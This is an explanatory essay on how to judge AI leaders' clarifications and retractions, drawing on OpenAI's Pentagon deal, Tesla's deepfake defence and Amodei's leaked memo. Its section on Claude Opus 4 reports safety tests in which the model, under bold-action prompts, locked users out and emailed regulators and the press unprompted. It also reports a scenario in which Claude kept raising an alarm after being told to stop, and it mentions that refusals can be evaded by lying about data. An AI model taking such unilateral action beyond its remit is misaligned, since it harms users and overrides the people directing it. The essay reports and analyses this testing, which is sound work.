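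It also mattered to Microsoft whether Altman meant it literally, because an earlier agreement between the companies had used AGI as a contractual trigger. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, disagreed with Altman in the same profile. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Expects to Get What He Wants* quotes Nadella as saying he didn't think "we are anywhere close" and adding, "It's not about Sam or me declaring it."

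On the Big Technology Podcast, Altman instead said of AGI that "we never defined that", and then, "okay, fine, we built AGIs", according to Windows Central. If "we" meant OpenAI, the company's own definition contradicts him. That definition is loose, but someone could at least try to measure how much paid work a system does better than people. If he meant the whole field, he was right, and commentators had been making the same complaint for years.

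The Algorithmic Bridge's *AGI Has Been Achieved Internally* discusses a remark by Sam Altman. On 18 September 2023, an account called Jimmy Apples posted on Twitter that AGI had "been achieved internally", meaning inside OpenAI. About a week later, Altman repeated the phrase on Reddit. *Sam Altman teases AGI* (Cheung, 2023) describes this as his first comment there in seven years. He soon edited the comment to add "obviously this is just memeing, y'all have no chill" (quoted in DailyAI) and to say that nobody would announce AGI in a Reddit comment.

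Calling a remark a joke withdraws more than calling it spiritual, because a joke doesn't assert anything. The excuse is easy to abuse, so it matters whether there were signs of the joke before anyone complained. Altman was copying a phrase that had been going round for a week, on a forum whose regulars knew it. He also left the original words in place above his edit. The Forbes remark came in an interview for a long magazine profile, and nothing in the quoted passage suggests that he was joking. It may still have been a bad idea to joke about AGI while running the company most likely to build it, particularly in front of people who were frightened of it.

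He can be plain when he wants to. In January 2025, as rumors of a secret breakthrough spread, he posted that "we are not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it" (Fortune, 2025). He named the rumor and denied it, so anyone with access to OpenAI's models could in principle have proved him wrong.

OpenAI's leaders made bolder claims during 2026. In July, ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reported an even larger claim, days after OpenAI's technology had hacked another company on its own. In September the company launched its GPT-6 Astra model, and Greg Brockman, its president, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When someone asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according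 to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026).

In September Brockman made his claim using "spiritual", the word Altman had used in February to take one back. The models had improved a lot since February, so a bolder claim may well have been fair. But readers couldn't tell from Brockman's answer what Astra would have had to fail at for him to withhold the claim. Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term.

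### The Pentagon agreement, as announced

None of these clarifications changed what anyone had to do. OpenAI had no duty to refuse federal guarantees before or after Friar and Altman posted. A company can also clarify a remark by changing a contract, policy or rule, which gives someone a right or takes one away. Readers can tell the two kinds apart by checking whether the other side may now demand or refuse something it could not before.

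OpenAI's agreement with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is a good case for this test because the company changed some terms and kept others. On 27 February 2026, after a dispute over Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and told military contractors to stop working with it. Shortly afterwards, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply AI for classified work.

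In a post that day, which The Intercept (2026) quotes, Altman named "prohibitions on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force" as two of OpenAI's most important safety principles. He wrote that the Pentagon agreed with them and "reflects them in law and policy", and that "we put them into our agreement". Most people would take this to mean that the contract banned domestic mass surveillance and the use of force without human responsibility.

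On Saturday OpenAI published *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which stated three red lines and quoted the relevant clauses. The red lines ruled out using OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The clauses were narrower, because they allowed the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes", and most of the limits that followed depended on what the law or the department's own policy already required.

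On surveillance, the contract listed the laws that intelligence work had to follow and barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", but it did not define "unconstrained" or mention data that the government buys. An agency can learn a great deal about people without intercepting anything by buying location histories and other personal records from commercial brokers. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's claim to have prevented mass domestic surveillance "misleading at best". Other critics asked who would decide whether a use was lawful, and pointed out that "mass surveillance" is not a legal term, so it means little to say that the law forbids it. Amodei also attacked the agreement in a leaked memo to Anthropic's staff.

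On weapons, the contract said that the system would not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". The clause forbade nothing where no such rule applied. The contract also required testing before the department used AI in autonomous systems, which would make little sense if the agreement banned every such use.

OpenAI had answers to some of this. It would run the models only in the cloud, and it argued that a fully autonomous weapon needs a model on the device itself. It also kept control of its safety software, including classifiers to detect forbidden uses, and its own cleared staff would be involved. These safeguards may work better than a contract clause, since a classifier can stop a request and a clause only gives OpenAI grounds to complain later. But OpenAI mostly controls the safeguards and could loosen them without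 asking anyone. The cloud argument is also weaker than it looks, because a weapon with a reliable data link could arguably take instructions from a model elsewhere.

OpenAI also said that a later change in the law would not loosen the limits, because the contract referred to laws and policies "as they exist today". The published clauses only partly support this. They give a date for one Pentagon directive, on autonomous weapons, but the sentence about human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without a date. Another clause may set the date, but OpenAI did not quote one.

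### What the March amendment changed

On Monday 2 March OpenAI added an update to the top of the same page and left the original text below it, so anyone can compare the two. OpenAI said it added the language "to make our principles as clear as possible", which makes the change sound like a clarification of wording.

| Subject | OpenAI's stated red line | Contract as published on 28 February | After the 2 March update |
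|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No "mass domestic surveillance" | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information | No intentional "domestic surveillance" |
| Purchased personal data | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Covered by the ban on deliberate tracking |
| Use by intelligence agencies such as the NSA | Not mentioned | Intelligence work allowed under listed laws | Department affirms no use without a new agreement |
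| Autonomous weapons | No use to direct them | No independent direction where other rules require human control | No change |

The surveillance terms changed in substance. The new clause drops "unconstrained" and says the department understands it to prohibit deliberate tracking of Americans, including through the purchase or use of commercial data. If an agency proposed to track Americans by running purchased location records through OpenAI's models, OpenAI could now point to a sentence that forbids it, whereas under Saturday's wording it would have had to argue from the word "unconstrained".

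OpenAI might say that the first version already covered this, and that it added the sentence only for readers who doubted it. If so, the department gave up nothing on Monday. If the first version didn't cover it, OpenAI had no good basis for writing on Saturday that it was "confident that this cannot happen". The company's description of the update fits the claim that it was already covered, but the change from "unconstrained monitoring" to "domestic surveillance" looks much more like a new restriction.

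The new text covers only intentional or deliberate surveillance, so it may not cover information about Americans that analysts pick up while watching someone else. It is also still qualified by its opening words, "consistent with applicable laws". The assurance about the NSA is weaker still, because OpenAI reports that the department "affirmed" it, but the contract language quoted in the update doesn't contain it. Until OpenAI shows a clause, the assurance is best treated as a statement by the department.

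The update added nothing about weapons. It did not change Altman's phrase about human responsibility for the use of force, the unconditional red line on OpenAI's page or the conditional clause in the contract. The quoted clause prohibits less than the red line does, so anyone relying on the red line is relying on OpenAI's engineering and its willingness to enforce its own policy.

The amendment also did little to help outsiders check compliance. OpenAI says it can use its systems to verify that nobody crosses the red lines, and that it could end the contract if the department broke the terms. Six days after the update, The Intercept told readers not to expect any proof. The public has to take even a real change in the department's obligations largely on trust, because the work is classified and OpenAI has published only selected clauses.

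## Check claims that a remark was misquoted, taken out of context or never made

Claims that a remark was misquoted, taken out of context or never made each need different evidence, though people often make them together. When Sarah Friar said that the full clip of her interview showed her real point, she accepted that the words were hers. Other speakers say that a report got their words wrong, or that a recording may be fake.

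If the invented chief executive says that a newspaper misquoted her podcast remark about shutting a project down, she means that she used other words, perhaps "we might shut it down". The complete recording settles the matter, as the original or an archived copy does for a post. A transcript is nearly as good, though transcribers mishear things. If nobody recorded the conversation, the next best evidence is notes from several people in the room, like those reporters took of Altman's remarks in London. She should also be able to say what her actual words were, because otherwise there is little to check.

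A leader who says that a newspaper took her out of context accepts the words but claims that the surrounding ones give them another meaning. For example, she may have been answering a host's question about what a perfectly cautious company would do. A reader can test her claim by restoring the missing passage and seeing whether it changes the disputed point. An explanation she adds a week later doesn't count as context, because listeners didn't have it at the time.

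If a leader says that she never made the remark and the recording is fake, the relevant evidence is where the file came from, how old the earliest copies are and who else was there. News reports from the day can often settle the question without forensic work. The speaker can too, since she usually knows whether she went on the podcast. Nobody can coherently claim that the same sentence was misquoted, taken out of context and never made, because complaining about context concedes that the words are genuine.

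### Sam Bowman's post about Claude Opus 4

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model, and Sam Bowman summarized the safety tests in a thread of 34 posts on X. Bowman was a senior safety researcher, not an executive, so he had less authority to speak for Anthropic than a chief executive would. Many readers still took one of his posts as a product announcement.

He wrote that if Claude "thinks you're doing something egregiously immoral," such as faking data in a drug trial, it would "use command-line tools to contact the press, contact regulators" and might also try to lock the user out of the relevant systems. VentureBeat and BGR reprinted the post. Austen Allred, who co-founded a coding school, asked in capital letters whether Anthropic had lost its mind.

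Bowman then deleted the post, explaining that it "was being pulled out of context". In a replacement post, he wrote that the behavior was not a new feature and was "not possible in normal usage". He also included the test conditions missing from the original post, which were unusually free access to tools and "very unusual instructions".

Anthropic had described those conditions in the model's system card, a report on its tests. Testers put Claude in scenarios where its users were doing something egregiously wrong and gave it access to a command line. They also added an instruction such as "take initiative" or "act boldly" to the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before any user types. Claude then "frequently" took very bold action.

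In the card's main example, Claude worked as an assistant at a simulated drug company. It found a plan to hide 55 serious adverse events from the US drug regulator while answering a simulated user's simple, loosely related question. Before the user could intervene, Claude emailed the regulator and a government inspector general, copying the financial regulator's whistleblower address and the newsroom ProPublica.

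| | Deleted post | Replacement post | System card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Claude "thinks" the user is doing something "egregiously immoral" | The model "sees" the user doing something "egregiously evil" | Egregious wrongdoing, written into the scenario |
| Tools | Command line | "unlimited access to tools" | Command line, with email in the main example |
| Instructions | Not mentioned | "unusual but not super exotic" prompting | "take initiative", "act boldly" and similar, with milder actions under subtler prompts |
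| What Claude does | Contacts press and regulators, tries to lock the user out | Tries to whistleblow by email | Locks users out, sends bulk emails to media and law enforcement |

### What the missing context changed

The context that Bowman complained about was in his own thread, in the post just before the deleted one. *Claude 4 You*, thezvi's long newsletter review of the model, reprints that earlier post, in which Bowman warned people to be careful about telling Opus to "be bold" or "take initiative" after giving it real-world tools. Anyone who read the posts in order would have understood the deleted one as an example of what could follow, but someone who saw it alone could reasonably conclude that Claude might report an ordinary user at any time. His complaint is therefore fair about when the behavior occurs, which is what frightened people.

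The context changes much less about what Claude does. The system card confirms every action in the deleted post, including the lockouts, which the replacement leaves out. The replacement also changes "thinks" to "sees", which drops the possibility that Claude is wrong and reads as though the user is guilty. Bowman hid nothing, since the next post in his thread and the system card both warned that the behavior could misfire. But someone who read only the replacement would get a milder picture than the tests support.

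The weakest part of his reply is "not possible in normal usage". The claim is true for someone chatting with a model that has no email account. It is harder to reconcile with his own replacement post, which called the prompting "not super exotic", or with the card's report of similar, somewhat less extreme actions under subtler prompts. An employee who uses a company's AI agent may also never see its system prompt, so the person Claude reports could be unaware that the developer had given it unusual instructions.

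Dubach reports in *Your AI Assistant Might Rat You Out* that the blogger Simon Willison gave a range of models evidence of fraud and an email tool, and found that "they pretty much all will" report the fraud. Another developer needed about 15 minutes to get the same behavior from OpenAI's o4-mini. These results support Bowman's statement that the behavior was not a special Claude feature. They also suggest that it was easier to trigger than "not possible in normal usage" implies. Giving an agent access to email is now fairly ordinary.

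The card also gives a rough measure of frequency, based on a classifier that Anthropic ran over 414 automated audit conversations per model to find surprising, high-impact actions that were not directly prompted. It flagged 58 conversations for Opus 4, or 14%, compared with 45 for the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 36 for Claude Sonnet 4, which was released alongside Opus 4. Whistleblowing was only one kind of action that counted, and the audits were designed to provoke bad behavior, so 14% is not the rate of whistleblowing in everyday use. The comparison between models is more useful, and it fits the card's statement that the behavior was not new but was somewhat more common in Opus 4.

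Bowman blamed the people who quoted him, but his sentence was partly at fault. In it, he wrote that Claude "will" do these things if it thinks badly enough of the user, without mentioning the prompt. People often share a post on X without its thread. His walk-back is a clarification, but it would have been more candid to add that he had left out a condition.

### Defenders and critics of the complaint

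Bowman's defenders thought the conditions answered most of the criticism. thezvi called the pull quote "terrible Twitter posting" but argued that Anthropic was warning about an unwanted behavior that hostile posts had presented as a plan. Dubach attributed most of the outrage to misunderstanding of those conditions. Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, worried that the backlash would lead other companies to publish less, and asked for test results to come with enough context for the public to understand them.

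VentureBeat reported that the new wording still did not convince critics that their data would be safe from intrusion. One person replied to Bowman's explanation by saying he would have fired Bowman immediately. Jeffrey Ladish, who studies AI risks, wrote that AI should never report users to the authorities on its own initiative. Supplying the missing context does not answer his objection, because he would object to the behavior under any prompt.

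The argument about artificial tests continued after the post. In July 2026 The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) described a scenario in which a fictional Dario Amodei told Claude to stop raising the alarm about a model that appeared to have failed a safety test. Claude kept raising it and helped an employee blow the whistle. The Bureau questioned how much deliberately constructed scenarios can prove, while the lead researcher said the findings still exposed serious gaps in control and accountability. Bowman also co-wrote *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on misbehaving AI agents that lists "coaching whistleblowers" among its case studies. Its subtitle and summary present these as case studies and the earlier blackmail results as "experimental scenarios", so a reader who quotes the opening will probably include some of the context.

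### Real errors in the coverage

Bowman could also have complained of being misquoted, though not by the outlets that reprinted his post. Ben Hyak, a startup founder, told his followers that an Anthropic researcher had "just said" Claude would call the police if it detected something illegal. Bowman had written "regulators" rather than police, and "egregiously immoral" rather than illegal. Hyak therefore misreported the post, even though the system card does mention emails to law enforcement.

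BGR quoted Bowman's explanation correctly but introduced it by saying he had called the post not entirely accurate. The quoted explanation contains no such admission. The paraphrase turned a clarification into a retraction, which could seriously mislead readers about what he still stood by.

VentureBeat originally called the whistleblowing a "feature", then corrected its article to say that this was wrong because Anthropic did not intentionally design the behavior. This gives Bowman's complaint some support, since a journalist who covers AI had drawn the same wrong conclusion as many other people. But the correction is incomplete, because the article still refers further down to "Anthropic's stated policy and feature".

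In each of these cases the quoted words were accurate, and the error was in someone's description. The Japan Times made the same kind of mistake when it loosely paraphrased Altman on leaving Europe. A leader who says "they misquoted me" may therefore have a good case against a headline or summary but none against the quotation, so it helps to ask which one she means.

### What deletion does to the record

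Deleting a post removes it from the speaker's account and breaks links to it, but doesn't withdraw the claim. Caponetto describes a retraction as something that has to reach the audience that relied on the original. When an author deletes a post without explanation, readers can't tell whether he changed his mind, spotted a typo or wanted to end the argument. Bowman did better by announcing the deletion, giving a reason and posting new wording.

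Deleting the tweet gained him little. One account's post announcing that an Anthropic researcher had "just deleted the tweet" drew 1.2 million views, by thezvi's count. Allred's attack, which had drawn 1.1 million views before Allred deleted it too, had at least linked to a live post. Deletion can also make a context problem worse, because someone who sees a screenshot of a deleted post can no longer click through to the warning above it. The copy without context then becomes the main one in circulation.

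Copies can preserve a post after its author deletes it. A site that saves threads kept a copy of Bowman's, news outlets printed the deleted wording, and thezvi quoted it beside the replacement. Anyone can crop or fake a screenshot, so a page saved by a web archive, which normally carries an address and a date, is better evidence. But archives miss many posts, particularly ones that last only an hour or two. When no archived copy exists, matching text in two outlets that saw the post independently is usually enough to confirm the wording. The author's own reply may also settle the question, as it did when Bowman acknowledged the earlier post and explained why he had deleted it.

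A speaker who wants readers to see the context can leave the original up and add to it. Altman did this with his joke on Reddit, and OpenAI did it with its page on the Pentagon agreement.

### Tesla and the recordings of Elon Musk

Bowman never denied writing his post. Tesla's lawyers went further in a lawsuit over the death of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer. His Model X hit a highway barrier in California in March 2018 while its Autopilot driver-assistance system was on. Huang's family blamed Autopilot, but Tesla said he was at fault because he was playing a video game on his phone.

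The family wanted to use remarks by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, about the safety of automated driving. In 2016, for example, he told a conference that autonomous driving was "basically a solved problem" and that two Tesla models could drive themselves "with greater safety than a person, right now". The family's lawyers sent Tesla requests for admission, which are written statements that the other side must admit or deny. Tesla replied that it could neither admit nor deny them.

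In February 2023 Judge Evette Pennypacker excused Musk from testifying for now, provided Tesla answered in writing, according to Bloomberg News' *Musk Spared From Testifying — for Now — in Suit Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2023). Tesla then consulted him, and McCarthy (2023) swore in *Declaration of Ryan A. McCarthy in Support of Tesla, Inc.'s Opposition* that Musk had kept no recordings or notes and could not recall every detail.

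In a brief filed on 20 April, Tesla (2023) still declined to confirm the recordings. It argued that Musk was the subject of many deepfakes, that a fake TED Talk showed him discussing cryptocurrency, and that some of the disputed remarks came from a TED Talk. The lawyers wrote that if someone could fake a whole interview, they could also fake a few words of one. But in the same brief, Tesla quoted its own statement that it "does not expect the file has been altered or manipulated". Tesla never alleged that any of the family's recordings was fake, but used the general existence of fakes as a reason not to answer.

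In the same brief, Tesla also denied some requests "as worded", saying that the family's lawyers had misquoted the recordings and left out important context. These positions can be consistent, because someone can misquote even a fake recording. But Tesla was checking the quotations closely enough to correct them while saying it could not tell whether the speaker was its own chief executive.

Ordinary evidence was available to check whether Musk made the 2016 remark. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's Attorneys Claim Deepfake Defense in Tesla Autopilot Case* pointed out that he made it in front of a full audience and several journalists, some of whom wrote about it that year. The video had been on YouTube since before the word "deepfake" existed.

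Pennypacker called Tesla's position "deeply troubling". She wrote that, by its logic, famous people could "simply say whatever they like in the public domain" and then avoid owning their words by pointing to the possibility of a deepfake. She also wrote that the court was "unwilling to set such a precedent" (Willison, 2023). In 2018, the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron had predicted that liars would find it easier to dismiss real recordings as people learned how easy recordings are to fake. They called this the liar's dividend (Michigan Public, 2023).

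The judge ordered Musk to answer questions under oath by video for up to three hours, but only about whether he was the person in the recordings. She gave the example "Is that you with Gayle King?", referring to a 2018 test drive with the CBS journalist. Tesla's lawyer told her that the company had not meant to suggest the videos were deepfakes, according to *Elon Musk's lawyers argue recordings of him touting Tesla Autopilot safety could be deepfakes* (Nayak and O'Kane, 2023). The judge did not find that Tesla had acted in bad faith, and she refused to punish the company because it had made efforts to respond.

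Tesla had one fair complaint, which was that the family had sent audio and video files without saying where they came from. The judge ordered the family to identify the sources. After comparing the files with the recordings at the web addresses the family supplied, Tesla (2023) told the court on 22 May that the statements "will now be authenticated", and asked it to cancel Musk's deposition as unnecessary. This was less than four weeks after the order for Musk to testify. The web addresses explain part of Tesla's change of position, but it could have looked up a well-known conference interview without them.

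A company can confirm that a recording is genuine without conceding that anyone was entitled to rely on it. Tesla could still have argued that Musk's remarks were mere puffery. Santa Clara County Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2023) records a June hearing on Tesla's motion for a protective order. Tesla settled with the family for an undisclosed sum in April 2024, a day before the trial was due to start, according to Fortune's *Tesla settles wrongful death lawsuit brought by family of Apple engineer* (2024).

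## Decide for whom the leader was speaking: personal views and unconsidered views

A leader can accept that a quotation is genuine and still disavow it. Her company may say that she was speaking in a personal capacity, so her remark doesn't indicate what the company will do. Or she may say that she spoke in haste and that the remark doesn't reflect her considered view. Outsiders can check the first claim against public facts, such as her job and where she was speaking. They can't see how much thought she gave the remark, but they can compare it with her more careful statements on the same subject.

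Dario Amodei disowned a leaked memo in March 2026, saying it did not reflect his considered views. That July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a public statement about being able to slow AI development. Most signed by name and many included their job titles, and it was not obvious whether they were signing for their employers.

### Amodei's memo to staff

Amodei wrote the memo on Friday 27 February 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from Anthropic's lawsuit against the government, describes the events of that afternoon. At 3:47 p.m. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, announced the supply-chain designation. OpenAI announced its own agreement the same day.

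Amodei sent his staff a memo within a few hours, apparently on the company's internal Slack chat, according to *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* (Goldman, 2026). The Information published it the following Wednesday, 4 March.

Some of Amodei's 1,600 words were plain abuse, such as calling many of Altman's comments "straight up lies" and OpenAI's employees "sort of a gullible bunch". But most of the passages quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* are arguments, and many of those could turn out to be right or wrong.

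He called the kind of technical safeguards in OpenAI's deal "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater". He argued that a model has no information on whether a human is checking its output, whether the people in a dataset are Americans, or how someone obtained the data, so a user can get past a refusal by lying about what the model is analyzing. He also wrote that the Pentagon's policy on human control of weapons was no real constraint, because Hegseth could change it on his own.

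He made two claims about the government's conduct. He said that near the end of the talks, the Pentagon offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about the analysis of "bulk acquired data", the use that worried Anthropic most. He also wrote that the administration disliked Anthropic partly because the company had not donated to Trump or given him "dictator-style praise", whereas OpenAI's leaders had.

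### What the apology covered

The day after the leak, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) apologized for "the tone of the post". He wrote that the post did not reflect his "careful or considered views" and called it "an out-of-date assessment of the current situation". He did not say that any factual claim in it was wrong.

An apology for tone covers the insults. It leaves the argument about safeguards where it was, since a rude sentence can still be true.

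The phrase about considered views is harder to interpret because the apology fits two readings. Amodei may have reconsidered the memo and disagreed with it, or he may have still believed all of it and wished he had put it more politely. He would hold opposite views of OpenAI's agreement in the two cases.

Calling the memo "out of date" suggests that it was at least partly right when he wrote it and that circumstances had since changed. Some had, as OpenAI had tightened the surveillance terms of its agreement on 2 March and Anthropic was talking to the Pentagon again. But the memo's claim about who had donated to Trump by February and its account of what the Pentagon had offered in a negotiation concerned past events, so six days could not make them out of date.

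Amodei was a little more forthcoming in an interview with The Economist, reposted as *An interview with Dario Amodei* (2026). He said he wanted to "completely apologise for this memo", not only for its tone, and suggested that OpenAI might have "improved" its terms since. According to TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei publicly apologizes for leaked internal memo criticizing Pentagon* (2026), he also described the memo as an unpolished Slack message in the informal style he uses with employees.

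The memo can be split into its claims and set beside what Amodei and his company said in more careful moments.

| Claim in the memo | More careful statements | After the apology |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safeguards are mostly "safety theater" | OpenAI may have "improved" its contract terms | Not withdrawn, since the claim was about technology |
| Hegseth alone can change the policy on human control | The apology repeats Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons | Not withdrawn |
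| The Pentagon wanted a phrase on bulk data removed | Anthropic had argued that existing law was not written for AI surveillance | Not withdrawn |
| The administration wanted donations and praise | Amodei apologized to officials he was dealing with | Unclear |
| OpenAI's employees are gullible | None | Covered by the apology for tone |

Amodei had clearly considered the concerns behind the second and third rows. He had set them out in emails to the Pentagon from December onward and in a long essay in January, and he had refused the Pentagon's terms over them in a public statement the day before he wrote the memo. A reader can still attribute those concerns to him. Nothing in his careful statements matches the remarks about Trump and about OpenAI's staff, so those are the parts of the memo he can most credibly call unconsidered.

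By Grace Paterson's standard, Amodei's apology fully disavows only the memo's tone. He admitted and condemned the tone and explained it by describing the day he had had, but he did none of this for the memo's factual claims. In the same paragraph, he made a milder version of the memo's complaint by saying that OpenAI itself had later called its agreement confusing.

Amodei had reasons to keep the apology narrow. Investors were pressing for peace with the Pentagon, but according to a Reuters report relayed by The Decoder, he could not be seen to capitulate without alienating employees and customers who admired his stand. By apologizing for his tone, he could offer officials something without telling those supporters he had been wrong. But he might have written much the same statement if he sincerely regretted the insults and still believed the claims. Some evidence also suggests that his change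 of tone was not just a response to the leak. At a Morgan Stanley event on Tuesday evening, the night before The Information published, he said that Anthropic and the department had "much more in common" than differences. He used almost the same words in Thursday's statement.

### Was he right to apologize?

Manton Reece, a blogger, found the memo "in poor taste, overly personal" and liked the apology as a way to correct the record (Reece, 2026). Some people who had sided with Anthropic against the Pentagon also criticized Amodei. They pointed out that many of the OpenAI employees he called gullible had signed open letters supporting Anthropic's red lines (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*). Their objection is a good one, and it disputes the insult's accuracy as well as its politeness.

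Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic's Amodei grows up on the job*, argued that Amodei still thought aloud like a professor among colleagues, even though Anthropic had become so large that anything its chief executive writes may become news. He also reported that the memo had spurred officials to carry out their threat to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

The court's timeline makes that last claim hard to accept. Hegseth formally made the designation on 3 March, the day before the leak, and the court found nothing to suggest that officials knew about the memo by then. The leak may well have damaged the talks, though. On the morning of 4 March the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that "we are very close here", and after the apology he posted that there was no active negotiation. Axios' *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo criticizing Trump* described the memo as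 having jeopardized the negotiations.

Others thought the apology was the mistake. Tangermann called it "groveling" in his headline, *Dario Amodei Issues Groveling Apology for Daring to Criticize Trump*. RoboRhythms argued in *Amodei’s Leaked Memo Was Right and the Apology Was the Mistake* that Pentagon contracts of 1 May had confirmed everything the memo predicted. Later contracts could support Amodei's forecast about weak safeguards, but they can't show that Altman had lied or that anyone at OpenAI was gullible. The apology did not separate the predictions from the insults, so people could defend or attack the memo as a whole.

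In August the court found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public. The following month, a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law. The August finding fits Amodei's general suspicion that the designation was not really about security, but it doesn't support his more specific claim about donations and praise.

On 17 March, twelve days after the apology, Michael cited the memo against Anthropic in a court declaration. Gregory Allen, an adviser at a Washington think tank, had argued that the government should let the matter go because Amodei had won over many AI researchers who distrusted defense work. A leader who disavows a remark can ask opponents to stop quoting it but can't make them, especially when he has not said which parts of it he no longer believes.

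### "Pacing the Frontier" and its signatures

Nobody could plausibly have called Amodei's memo a private opinion, because he sent it to his whole staff as chief executive and it concerned the company's own negotiations. It is less clear whether someone who signs an open letter is speaking for their company. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on 28 July, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask any company to slow down yet. The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta's AI division.

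The site presents the text as a statement from employees, not companies. It also carries a note that the signers' comments are "made in a personal capacity" and may differ from their employers' views. But the note appears above a section of personal comments, where some signers explained their reasons. The list of signatures has a separate heading and no such note, and it gives each signer's employer and often a job title, including "CEO, Anthropic". Applying the disclaimer to the signatures therefore extends it beyond the comments it covers, although an employee's signature doesn't normally bind an employer even without a disclaimer.

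akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list from launch day, counted 1,134 signers, of whom 267 were anonymous. Almost a quarter of them, in other words, wanted to be counted without being identified. The total kept growing, and Willison later gave it as 1,324.

These numbers are impressive for an open letter, but they don't show what most employees thought. Andrew Trask compared the number of signers with the companies' staff numbers on LinkedIn and found that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi reprints his figures and adds that senior people signed at a much higher rate. However many employees signed, the statement could become company policy only if a company adopted it.

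Anthropic immediately wrote, "We support this petition," and pointed out that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed it, as had several co-founders and senior staff. It had used Amodei's signature to show how seriously it took the issue, so it could hardly claim later that he had signed only for himself.

OpenAI was a little less direct. In the statement thezvi quotes, the company said that the world might one day need to slow frontier development and that it hoped to contribute to US-led work on the tools for doing so. It did not mention the petition or its signers. thezvi counts this as an endorsement, which is fair as to the substance. Altman was not among the leading OpenAI signers thezvi names. But according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), he told reporters the next day that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language.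 If so, the company influenced a text that the public read as a message from its workers.

It is harder to tell whether the signers at Google and Meta spoke for their companies. Senior people at both signed, but neither thezvi nor Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that either company adopted the statement or that any company distanced itself from it. Given this silence, Zhao's signature is evidence of what Meta's chief AI scientist thinks but only weak evidence of what Meta will do. The signature was also easy for Meta to tolerate, since the signers were asking for something from Washington and nothing from Meta.

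### A signed company text and a personal donation

In April 2026 OpenAI published a document called "Our Principles" and credited it to Altman. TechRadar's *‘We will learn quickly and course-correct’* said the credit made it look like "something of a personal mission statement" and compared it with his blog. The resemblance is real, but OpenAI could not credibly call the document his personal view, because it published the text under a title that includes "our". Altman also wrote as "we" and described "our goal" as getting truly general AI to as many people as possible, which is a goal only a company could have.

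Altman had used "we" differently eleven months before the TechRadar article, when he wrote on his own blog that "we are past the event horizon". He seems to have meant humanity. OpenAI could have disowned that forecast by saying that he published it on his own site and that it described the world rather than the company's plans. It could not disown "Our Principles" in the same way, because it had put its name on that page.

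Altman's signature makes the document harder for him to disown too, since he can't blame a communications department for it. But TechRadar found the principles softer and more flexible than principles ought to be, and the line "we will learn quickly and course-correct" indicates that they may change.

It can also be unclear whether a leader is donating money personally or for the company. The Decoder reports that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to a pro-Trump super PAC, a fund that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Amodei's memo attributed the donations to "OpenAI/Greg", as if the company and its president were one donor. Amodei could have issued a specific correction naming the couple as the reported donors.

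If OpenAI called that gift personal, it would be right about whose money it was, but that would not answer the other half of Amodei's complaint, that the gift helped OpenAI with an administration that was both regulating and buying AI. An executive can benefit his employer by spending his own money, and this donation was large enough that it is reasonable to ask whether it did so. But a possible benefit doesn't prove that he gave the money on OpenAI's behalf or that the government did anything in return.

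### Testing a personal label

The speaker's role in the company matters most. Sam Bowman, the researcher who deleted his post about Claude, also signed "Pacing the Frontier". His signature shows what one well-informed employee believes, and Anthropic could disagree with him without contradicting itself. Amodei signed too, but he runs the company, so Anthropic could not disown his view as easily. A chief scientist falls somewhere between them, with authority over research but much less over what the company tells Congress.

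The next thing to check is the channel. A post on a company's website or a message to its whole staff is company communication unless something in it shows otherwise. A personal blog, or a petition that says its signers act as individuals, gives some support to the label "personal views". An interview may be personal or official, since journalists usually invite executives because of their jobs. Using an informal channel like Slack may show that the author wrote quickly, but not that he wrote as a private person.

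The subject of the remark can override both. A chief executive who gives her opinion of a sugar tax is probably speaking for herself, even on the company's stage. If she writes on her own blog that her company's next model is too dangerous to release, she is discussing a decision she may soon make as chief executive. Forecasts about AI in general fall in between, and it is often fair to call them personal views.

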